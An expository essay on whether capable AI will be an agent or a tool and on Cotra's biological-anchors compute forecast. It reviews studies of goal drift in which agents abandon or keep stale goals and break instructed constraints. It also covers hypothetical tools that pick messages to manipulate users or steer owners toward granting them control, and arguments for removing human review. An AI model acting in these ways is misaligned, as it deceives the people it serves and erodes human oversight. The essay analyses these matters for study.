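# Whether capable AI will be agentic, and forecasting its arrival from biological anchors

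## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

Two disputes recur in the literature on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The first is whether a very capable AI will be an agent or remain a tool. An agent chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them and adjusts when circumstances change, while a tool calculates and displays answers for people to act on. The second is when such AI will arrive, and whether anyone can estimate the date by comparing the computation needed to build it with the computation that brains, human lifetimes or evolution have used.

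A route planner illustrates the first question. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. A self-driving car could use the same route-finding software, but after the passenger named a destination, the car would drive there and steer around a closed road without anyone approving the individual turns. The core calculation could be identical in both products, but the driver carries out the result in the first and the machine does so in the second. This difference matters little for a trip across town. It matters more for a system able to plan a research programme or run a company, and people disagree about whether such systems can remain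 tools that leave the action to a person.

The second question concerns a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made in 2020. She wanted to know when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could observe that directly, so she estimated the year in which some project would be able to afford the computing power to train a system that capable. This depended on how much computation the training would take, how much computation money would buy in a given year, and how much money anyone would spend. She estimated the training computation by treating the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. The forecast was the first year in which the money spent would buy enough computation. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that her median was about 2050, with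 roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

### Models and training

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a text-writing model that the company OpenAI released in 2020, has more than a hundred billion of them. An automatic procedure called training sets the parameters, so engineers don't pick them by hand. Training runs the model on one example after another, measures how far off each result was, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it.

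Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), contrasts this with ordinary programming. A programmer who wants a list of matching records from a database can write out every step. Nobody knows how to write out the steps for telling a photograph of a dog from one of a cat. So engineers start with a network in a random state, show it a million labelled photographs, and adjust its internal wiring a little after each one. This method needs many examples, and each one takes processing power.

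Engineers train models in two main ways, and both disputes depend partly on the difference. In one, training by prediction, the data already contain the right answer. A language model reads the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to each possible next word, which is then checked against the word that came next in the text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.8 gives about 0.2. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text.

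Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding the results of its actions, without giving it correct answers to copy. A chess program plays a whole game, receives a reward if it wins, and the training procedure makes the moves that led to wins more likely in future. The reward might also come from a person's rating or from an automatic test of whether software works. One difficulty is that a single result after dozens of moves doesn't show which of them deserved the credit. Each move also changes the position the system faces next, whereas a model learning to predict a fixed text doesn't influence the text it will see. The developers of current AI assistants use both methods, usually prediction first.

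Cost also depends on the length of the task. Karnofsky points out that a million attempts at an hour-long task cost far more than a million attempts at a one-second task. Some long tasks can be broken into short ones (a model that can write a good next sentence can write an essay by doing so repeatedly), but it is unclear how much of the hardest work people do can be broken up this way.

### FLOP and orders of magnitude

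Forecasters measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which is the number of operations a machine does per second.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on trends in AI. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, Scott Alexander (2022) mentions a Japanese supercomputer that does about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At full speed, that machine would need 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, to train PaLM. Alexander also puts the price of computation in 2020 at roughly a dollar for 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the operations for PaLM would cost about $25 million. Training a model takes far more compute than using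 it once. GPT-3 needed months of training on giant machines, but it then ran on fairly modest ones.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because many of their inputs are too uncertain for anything finer. The estimate of the brain's computation that Cotra used, for instance, ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of ten thousand.

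An error in the estimate of required compute shifts the forecast date less than its size suggests, because the price of computation has fallen exponentially. If the price halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, computation becomes ten times cheaper in about eight years, since a tenfold drop takes about 3.3 halvings. An estimate that is wrong by one order of magnitude then moves the forecast by about eight years, and by less if budgets are growing or algorithms are improving at the same time. An error of four orders of magnitude would still move it by decades.

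### Transformative AI and AGI

The forecast is of transformative AI (TAI), Open Philanthropy's term for AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term with a loose definition, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and then a more detailed one that a later observer could check. By the detailed definition, AI is transformative if it could, unaided, do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also counts if it could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons and other AI-centred technology count too if they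 themselves drive a change of that size.

People tend to underestimate how large a change the term "transformative AI" describes. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's at the foundation, found that most readers took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. So he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. On those charts, the change after the Industrial Revolution is far larger than the changes after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars, and a very profitable new industry would fall well short of it.

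Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the older and more familiar term. It means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but authors differ widely on how capable it must be. Karnofsky quoted a definition of AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that a human being can. Four years earlier, summarising the Singularity Institute's views, he had described it as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. Two people who largely agree about the technology can therefore give dates for "AGI" that are many years apart.

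The term AGI describes what a system can do, while transformative AI describes a system's effect on the world. A system that only read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up research enough to be transformative, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Neither definition mentions goals, so transformative AI could be a set of excellent tools used by human scientists or an agent working alone.

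### The conversations of 2021

The two disputes came together in a series of written conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) organised in late 2021. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Karnofsky had criticised it in 2012 for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. Its best-known researcher is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Even opponents such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call him the central figure of the AI safety community.

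The first of the main conversations took place on the chat platform Discord between 5 and 12 September 2021. Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. MIRI's index of the series lists the subject as the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Much of the debate was about the narrower question of whether an AI able to do something drastic enough to protect the world from every later AGI would have to be a dangerous kind of agent. Yudkowsky thought it would, and Ngo was sceptical.

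Cotra's forecast came up a little later in the same series. She had posted her report, usually called Bio Anchors, in September 2020. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were still in flux and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and she asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media. The report was influential anyway. Cotra took part in two of the September conversations. On 1 December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long critique of her method written as a fictional dialogue, and Karnofsky replied on 23 December. By then Karnofsky had a stake in both disputes, since he had coined the phrase "tool AI" and was defending a forecast made at his own foundation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, lists him as a co-founder who led it for many years and left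 in 2024.

MIRI published these exchanges, almost unedited, as *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, with participants from DeepMind, Oxford and several smaller research groups. Many readers will have met them through Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. His *Practically-a-book review* (Alexander, 2022), published on 18 January, covered Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, and the next review in the sequence covered Yudkowsky's dispute with Cotra. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final conversations and pointed readers to that second review.

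Several other people and organisations have shaped one dispute or the other. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the fullest account of capable AI without a single agent at its centre. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, wrote a widely read 2016 essay arguing that tools would give way to agents. In forecasting, Epoch AI tracks the compute, cost and performance of models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes dated scenarios and revises them as evidence comes in.

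### How the two questions bear on each other

Answering one question does not settle the other. If Cotra's method were exactly right and training a transformative model became affordable in 2050, we would know how much computation the training takes and what it costs, but the same number of FLOP could train either a system that drafts plans for people to read or one that carries out its plans. Similarly, a proof that every sufficiently capable system must pursue goals would be consistent with the first such system appearing in 2030 or in 2130.

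For anyone concerned with risk, the answer to each question affects the significance of the other. If capable systems will be agents whose goals may differ from those of their makers, people need to learn how to control them before they arrive, so an early date is alarming. If they will be tools, an early date still brings upheaval, but the danger lies more in how people use them. The date also affects practical decisions. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and said this view was important to giving the risks of AI as high a priority as his foundation planned to.

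The two disputes also share one unknown, which is how long the tasks must be on which a transformative system trains. If the system can learn what it needs from short exercises such as predicting the next word, Bio Anchors implies that training will take less computation and that the system will arrive earlier. If it must instead attempt projects lasting weeks or years and learn from how they turn out, the computation required grows by several orders of magnitude. Ngo and others have thought that training on such long projects is the kind most likely to produce systems with goals of their own.

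## What makes an AI system an agent

Whether training on long projects gives a system goals of its own depends on what counts as having a goal. People use the word "agentic" for at least four properties. The first is the ability to act. A language model that can only print text becomes more agentic in this way when somebody connects it to a web browser or a bank account, although the model itself hasn't changed. The second is working for a long time without supervision, which a thermostat does for years. The third is planning toward an outcome, as a chess program does when it looks many moves ahead, even though it can affect only the board. The fourth is having stable aims, meaning that the same objective shapes what the system does across unrelated tasks, including tasks that nobody set with that objective in mind.

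Companies that advertise an agent usually mean that it has tools and needs little supervision, while arguments about the dangers of AI mostly concern planning and stable aims. A coding assistant with full access to a company's servers can do a lot of damage by mistake even if it carries no aim from one task to the next.

### Six traits, and a narrower concept

Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky's opponent in the September 2021 debate, had broken agency down into six traits a year earlier in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020):

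- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes.
- Scale: its choices respond to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: the whole system works toward the single plan it judges best.
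- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, instead of repeating the same pattern.

Each trait comes in degrees, and Ngo considers a system an agent if it scores highly on most of them. He wants its goal to last more than a few minutes, but not necessarily forever. People fall short on some traits too, for example when they keep a promise without weighing the consequences.

Ngo later conceded that "scale" was an awkward name, because the trait depends on how a system thinks about its goal as well as on the goal itself. Somebody who wants a coffee could order ten to be slightly surer that one arrives, but hardly anyone does, because the goal comes with an understood context. An AI might hold all its goals this way, but Ngo was unsure whether training would produce such goals or ones that a system pursues regardless of context.

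Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a narrower concept because his argument concerns systems that might try to gain power. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A planner also has "strategic awareness" if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and their surroundings. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans.

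These definitions deliberately don't require the planner to maximise anything, store its goal explicitly, or want anything between tasks. They don't require the ability to act either, so a system that only answers questions can qualify. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify for that alone, because it would have to be writing the plan in order to promote some objective it has. Carlsmith lists confusion about these concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

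### Goals as predictions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an observer may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it doesn't require anything inside the system to correspond to the goal. Other philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, held that a system has goals only if it represents them internally. Ngo's more practical objection was that the stance works well on familiar things because we already know roughly what they might want, but we lack that knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters.

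MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They assume that the system pursues a particular utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), predict its choices from that assumption, and score the system by how much better the predictions are than random guessing.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The assumed utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that wants cheese may still be clumsy, so the method allows for every level of success, and for each level it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it on average. This avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single choice, the resulting behaviours all have the form

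P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better action more and more reliably. The probability of going toward the cheese is e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β). Setting β to ln 2, or about 0.69, makes this 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse.

The last step is to score the predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 and one that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well.

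When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a set of candidates for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it.

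The measure can miss a goal if it concerns something the researchers didn't think to record. A high score can also mean little, because any system whose behaviour is fixed appears perfectly devoted to the goal of doing exactly what it does. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. For anyone worried about hidden aims, a more serious limit is that the score covers only the situations in which the system was running. A system that aims to do a task well and one that aims to please its testers will score the same until they face a situation where those aims lead to different actions.

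Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. This is a strong objection to claims that a system really has a particular goal. It matters less for predicting whether a system will keep going after a setback, which an experiment can check.

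### Tests on language models

A system that fails at a task may be incapable of it, or may not have used the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

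A model would score 0.75 if random choices gave towers averaging 15 cm, its abilities allowed 17 cm, and it built towers of 16.5 cm. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, the researchers asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated which tower it would have chosen if it had measured every block as carefully as in this separate task. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers while the environment replaced one action in five with a random one. Eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each made 30 attempts at every task with three, four and five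 blocks.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given five blocks, measured each one once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Session length did not fully explain the shortfall, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long session. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for their successors.

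In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square, and also looked inside the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of attempts. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress, and that this competed with its instruction.

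They also trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore look like competent pursuit of the goal based on an inaccurate representation of the grid. A test of behaviour alone would have counted these errors against the model. The evidence is only correlational, and simple changes to the internal activity didn't reliably change the moves.

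None of this shows that a model's aims are stable. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave models a goal in a stock-trading simulation and then pressured them to abandon it. All the models drifted, and they drifted more over long runs. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test over 30 steps and found essentially no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, it often drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal in that experiment. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions partway through, and Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal.

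Much of the apparent steadiness seems to come from the text in front of the model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a possible mechanism in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. From the model's internal activity, they could describe the next sub-task (checking for palindromes, say) about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time once the new line had been indented. Copying that activity into the model while it worked on a program in another language usually made it carry out the same operation there. On the researchers' account, though, the model repeatedly re-reads the instructions, compares them with the code written so far, and works out what is left to do. It does not seem to carry the goal forward from word to word.

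Some agents also show hints of standing preferences. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes coding agents that had to add features while obeying a constraint in their instructions. When the constraint conflicted with other values, the agents broke it much more readily in one direction than in the other. If they broke it only out of confusion, the violations would probably be more even.

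### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems. Some of the verdicts are judgement calls.

| System | Ngo's six traits | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Intentional stance | Maximum entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Almost none | No | No | Works, but adds little | Maximal for room temperature |
| Chess engine | High on planning, consequentialism and flexibility | Yes | No | Works very well | High for winning |
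| Google Maps | Some planning and consequentialism | Doubtful | No | Works for the route displayed | Depends on the driver |
| Language model writing a schemer's lines | Belong to the character | Unclear | Unclear | Works for the character | Uninformative if based on the text |
| Coding agent in a loop | High on several, within the task | Yes, during the task | Possible | Works well | High for passing tests, if it usually succeeds |

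The definitions disagree most about the thermostat. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so assuming that it "wants" a certain temperature predicts its behavior perfectly. It therefore gets the same score per decision as the mouse that never misses. Carlsmith excludes it because it doesn't plan. His definition fits the usual worry better, because that worry is about systems finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and a thermostat will never do that.

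Joe Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an agentic planner, but its model of the world covers only a board, so it can't represent power over people. Daniel Dennett's approach, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals, is most useful in cases like this. An observer who can't trace a chess engine's calculations can still predict that it will take an undefended queen.

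Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, searches for a good route much as a chess engine searches for a good move. Whether it is an agentic planner depends on whether displaying a route counts as carrying out a plan. Its maximum entropy score for travel time depends on whether drivers follow its directions. The score could be high if they do, but it would be zero if they all ignored the screen, because a system scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect.

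The fourth case has two possible agents, the character and the model. A language model writes dialogue for a character who is plotting to poison the king, and the best way to predict the next line is to ask what the poisoner wants. This is evidence about the character. The model may have a different kind of goal, such as ending the scene on a lie, and Sen Sharma and colleagues' results make it plausible that it chooses such things before writing them. Having such a goal would not imply that the model wants to deceive the reader.

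A coding agent is often the same sort of model inside a simple program. The program gives the model a task, runs the command it suggests, shows it the result, and repeats this until the tests pass or somebody stops it. This loop lets the system carry out plans and adjust them when they fail. Carlsmith's definition allows for a planner that has objectives only once someone gives it a task. Strategic awareness is harder to rule out than it was for the chess engine, because a model trained on large amounts of internet text may know a good deal about computers, companies and being switched off. It is unclear whether the model uses that knowledge when it plans.

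### The claims in dispute

One claim is that people will build agents. If an agent is a system that uses tools with little supervision, they already have, since products such as Claude Code and Cursor let a model work through multi-step coding tasks with minimal oversight. People still dispute whether agents will displace systems that leave the final action to a person in the work that matters most.

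A further claim is that capability requires agency, meaning that beyond some level of ability, a system can't do science or devise a business strategy without planning toward outcomes, even if it only displays text. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible for some tasks, since a system that answers hard questions may need to plan what to read and which lines of reasoning to follow. He also warns that people have a poor record of inferring what an AI will need for a task from the way humans do it. A more ambitious version, which draws on the mathematics of rational choice, is that any sufficiently capable system will act as if it were maximising a utility function.

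The last claim is that training produces goals nobody chose. A developer rewards a system for one thing, and the system acquires a stable aim that is slightly or very different, perhaps without anyone noticing. This could happen even if people did not want to build agents and a system could be capable without being one. The block-stacking and stock-trading experiments measured how well a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, so they provide little evidence about whether it has any other goal.

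## Whether tool AI would lose out to agents

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute assumed AGI would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool like Google Maps. Such a program would use a fixed set of data to calculate which action scores best on some measure, then show the user that action, its expected intermediate results, and other high-scoring actions. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can write a step that displays the action and leave out the step that performs it.

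Karnofsky thought nearly all software could already run this way. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers when it played *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its top candidates with a score for each. He also suspected that intelligence always involves listing options and scoring them before acting, though he said he was not highly confident of this. A tool in his sense has no goals, so it has no reason to mislead anyone, and people can inspect its reasoning and test it before they rely on it. This makes it different from an "oracle", a system with goals of its own that people lock in a box and question.

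Karnofsky answered three objections in advance. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting some and explain why, and people could let it skip particular review steps once those steps had proved reliable. A tool that was improving its own code could stop after a set number of rounds and hand over a new tool. To the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did, Karnofsky replied that anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That reply addresses what to do about such people but leaves open whether tools would lose the race.

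### What happens when a system displays a plan

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts each outcome and reports the best one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that nothing can solve hard problems this way, and that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. People took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by doing mathematics and inventing new algorithms. He argued that a tool that planned better than people would have to do original research too, and that its answer would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user asked for.

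Yudkowsky also thought the display step was much harder than it sounds. Suppose a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Nobody can check this by reading an explanation, because people can't work out how the protein will fold. Plans could be scored partly on whether the user understands them, but then the system would be selecting its words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will inevitably die of it soon. He kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost.

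Much of this disagreement depends on whether the system scores each plan by what would happen if the user carried it out, or each message by what will happen once the user has read it. Suppose treatment A would give a patient 100 units of benefit, but only half of patients would follow an honest description of it. Treatment B would give 80 units, and nine in ten would follow an alarming description. A system that scores plans picks A, because 100 is more than 80. A system that scores messages picks the alarming description of B, because its expected benefit is 0.9 × 80 = 72 units, compared with 0.5 × 100 = 50 for the honest description of A. Karnofsky's tool scores plans, and displaying an answer doesn't require it to score messages instead.

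Training might, however, because a developer who rewards a model for answers that people like is scoring messages, whatever the developer intended. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this has been a serious obstacle for OpenAI, because fluent but wrong answers easily fool the people who rate them.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. A tool looks for the plan that makes the best use of its owner's resources, and the tool is one of those resources. So for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could find might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of something complicated, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do as it suggests.

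Armstrong called this a "somewhat weaker argument", and it supports less than its title claims. It shows only that the top-ranked plan might involve giving the system more control. A tool that scores plans still gains nothing from having its plan adopted, and a user who reads "connect me to your bank account" can refuse. The danger is greatest when the plan is too complicated for the user to notice what it does, which is also when a superhuman planner would be most valuable. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that the tool could suggest a plan that creates such an agent and then stop.

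Karnofsky had guessed that AI experts must have strong reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. In 2016 he wrote for Open Philanthropy that he no longer believed this after getting to know the field. He had changed his mind about the experts, which doesn't settle whether a tool would be safer.

### The cost of keeping a person in the loop

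Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally makes suggestions. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, and a car doesn't ask before it applies stability control. People notice the programs that consult them, but most code acts by itself because human advice costs too much or adds too little. Gwern built this into a general prediction, which has roughly these steps:

1. People usually want a result, such as being at the airport, and advice is only a means to it.
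2. If a person must approve each action, that person's time limits how fast the whole process can run.
3. As AI improves, the person accounts for a growing share of the time and contributes less to the quality.
4. In markets and wars, those who remove the person gain an advantage, and some of them will do it.
5. People will therefore prefer agents to tools, unless the agents are considerably worse.

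The second step is an application of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If the AI does a fraction p of the work, measured by time, and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour of human review, so that p is 0.9. However fast the AI becomes, the review still takes an hour, so the job can never run more than ten times faster. Gwern's own example is a trading program in which a human overseer causes half the delay, so it can never run more than twice as fast.

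| Speed of the AI's part | Total time | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 10 hours | None | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 9.2 times | 12 times |
| Infinitely fast | 1 hour | 10 times | Unlimited |

The last column shows why Gwern expects the pressure to drop the review to grow. At the start, a firm that dropped it would save one hour in ten, which is hardly worth the risk. Once the AI is a hundred times faster, the review takes up 92% of the time, and a competitor that skips it finishes twelve jobs for each one the firm finishes.

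But Amdahl's law limits only how quickly a single job finishes. A firm with ten reviewers can check ten jobs at once, so in a lot of office work the limit is the reviewers' wages. Reviewers can also check just one job in ten, which cuts the average review time from an hour to six minutes but lets the other nine go ahead without approval. A system used this way is already close to being an agent, and the arrangement resembles Karnofsky's suggestion of dropping review steps that had proved unnecessary. The law matters most where delay itself causes the loss, as in high-frequency trading.

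For the third step, Gwern's best evidence comes from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters won by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong thing, increasingly decided the games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. But chess suits the argument unusually well, because the rules never change, everyone agrees who won, and a lost game does little harm.

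Errors elsewhere can cost a lot more, so a review may still be worth paying for. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one job in 100, a reviewer catches half of these, and the review costs $50 including the delay. Each review then prevents 0.005 mistakes on average, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs more than $10,000. If the agent improves to one mistake in 1,000 jobs, the threshold rises to $100,000. Better AI therefore removes people from decisions where mistakes cost little well before it removes them from decisions where mistakes cost a lot. It might never remove them from decisions where a single mistake could destroy the firm, provided that reviewers can still recognise such a mistake. Gwern doubts that they will be able to, because people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to check them.

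The fourth step also depends on who bears the damage from mistakes. A firm will drop its reviewers too early if the damage falls on other people, and too late if a court would make it pay more than the damage was worth. If the law requires a human signature, the firms it covers have no choice. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. He gives the example of military drones, which the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee. By 2019, on his account, the Pentagon had moved from promising human control in its papers to discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit afterwards.

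Given these points, the economic argument seems right that AI will shift from tools toward agents, but how far is much less certain. The argument is most convincing for work in which delays do serious harm and mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse.

### Choosing what to compute

Gwern considers a second argument more important. The economic argument allows that a tool might be just as intelligent as an agent and merely slower to use. This one denies it:

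1. Thinking and learning involve choices, such as which part of a problem to look at, how long to work on it and what data to gather.
2. A system that makes these choices well gets better answers, or the same answers for less computation.
3. A system learns to make them well by trying things and seeing what pays off, which is also how it learns to act.
4. The best agents will therefore answer questions better than the best tools.

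Yudkowsky had made a shorter version of this argument before 2012. His main claim, which appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of Karnofsky's essay, was that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, and it didn't explain why so much powerful software worked well as a tool. Gwern's essay gives a long list of cases.

A simple example is learning where a boundary lies. Suppose the correct label changes from "no" to "yes" somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, and a system must locate the change to within 0.001. If it gets labels at random points, it needs about 1,000. If it can choose the points, it can get the label at the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Ten labels are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The gain is usually far smaller in realistic problems, but Karnofsky's tool has fixed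 data and couldn't make any of these choices by itself.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a more impressive case. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which brought it to roughly professional level. It then played against itself, reached positions that were not in any human game, and became better than any person. Programs that learn only from human games may also respond badly to a hopeless line of play, because good players avoid it and the data contain no examples of how to punish it.

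Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose to do nothing except communicate. The strategies available to a tool are therefore a subset of those available to an agent, so the agent's best strategy must score at least as well as the tool's. The proof is correct, but it allows the two scores to be equal, and Gwern says that someone could accept the proof and still believe that tools are just as intelligent.

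The proof also compares the best possible strategies, whereas a developer gets whatever strategy training finds. A larger set takes more data and computation to search. Gwern himself adds the condition that the agent needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from its exploration. By the same reasoning, the worst agent is at least as harmful as the worst tool, since A contains every strategy in T. A buyer who cares about the worst case can accept the proof and still choose the tool.

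The more serious difficulty is that "choosing" covers very different things. Gwern counts attention as choosing. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some of the words it has read than to others. Training adjusts those weightings to make the model's predictions more accurate, which involves nothing outside the computer. A network can be very good at this without having any aim that concerns the world, and such a network is not a planner on Carlsmith's definition.

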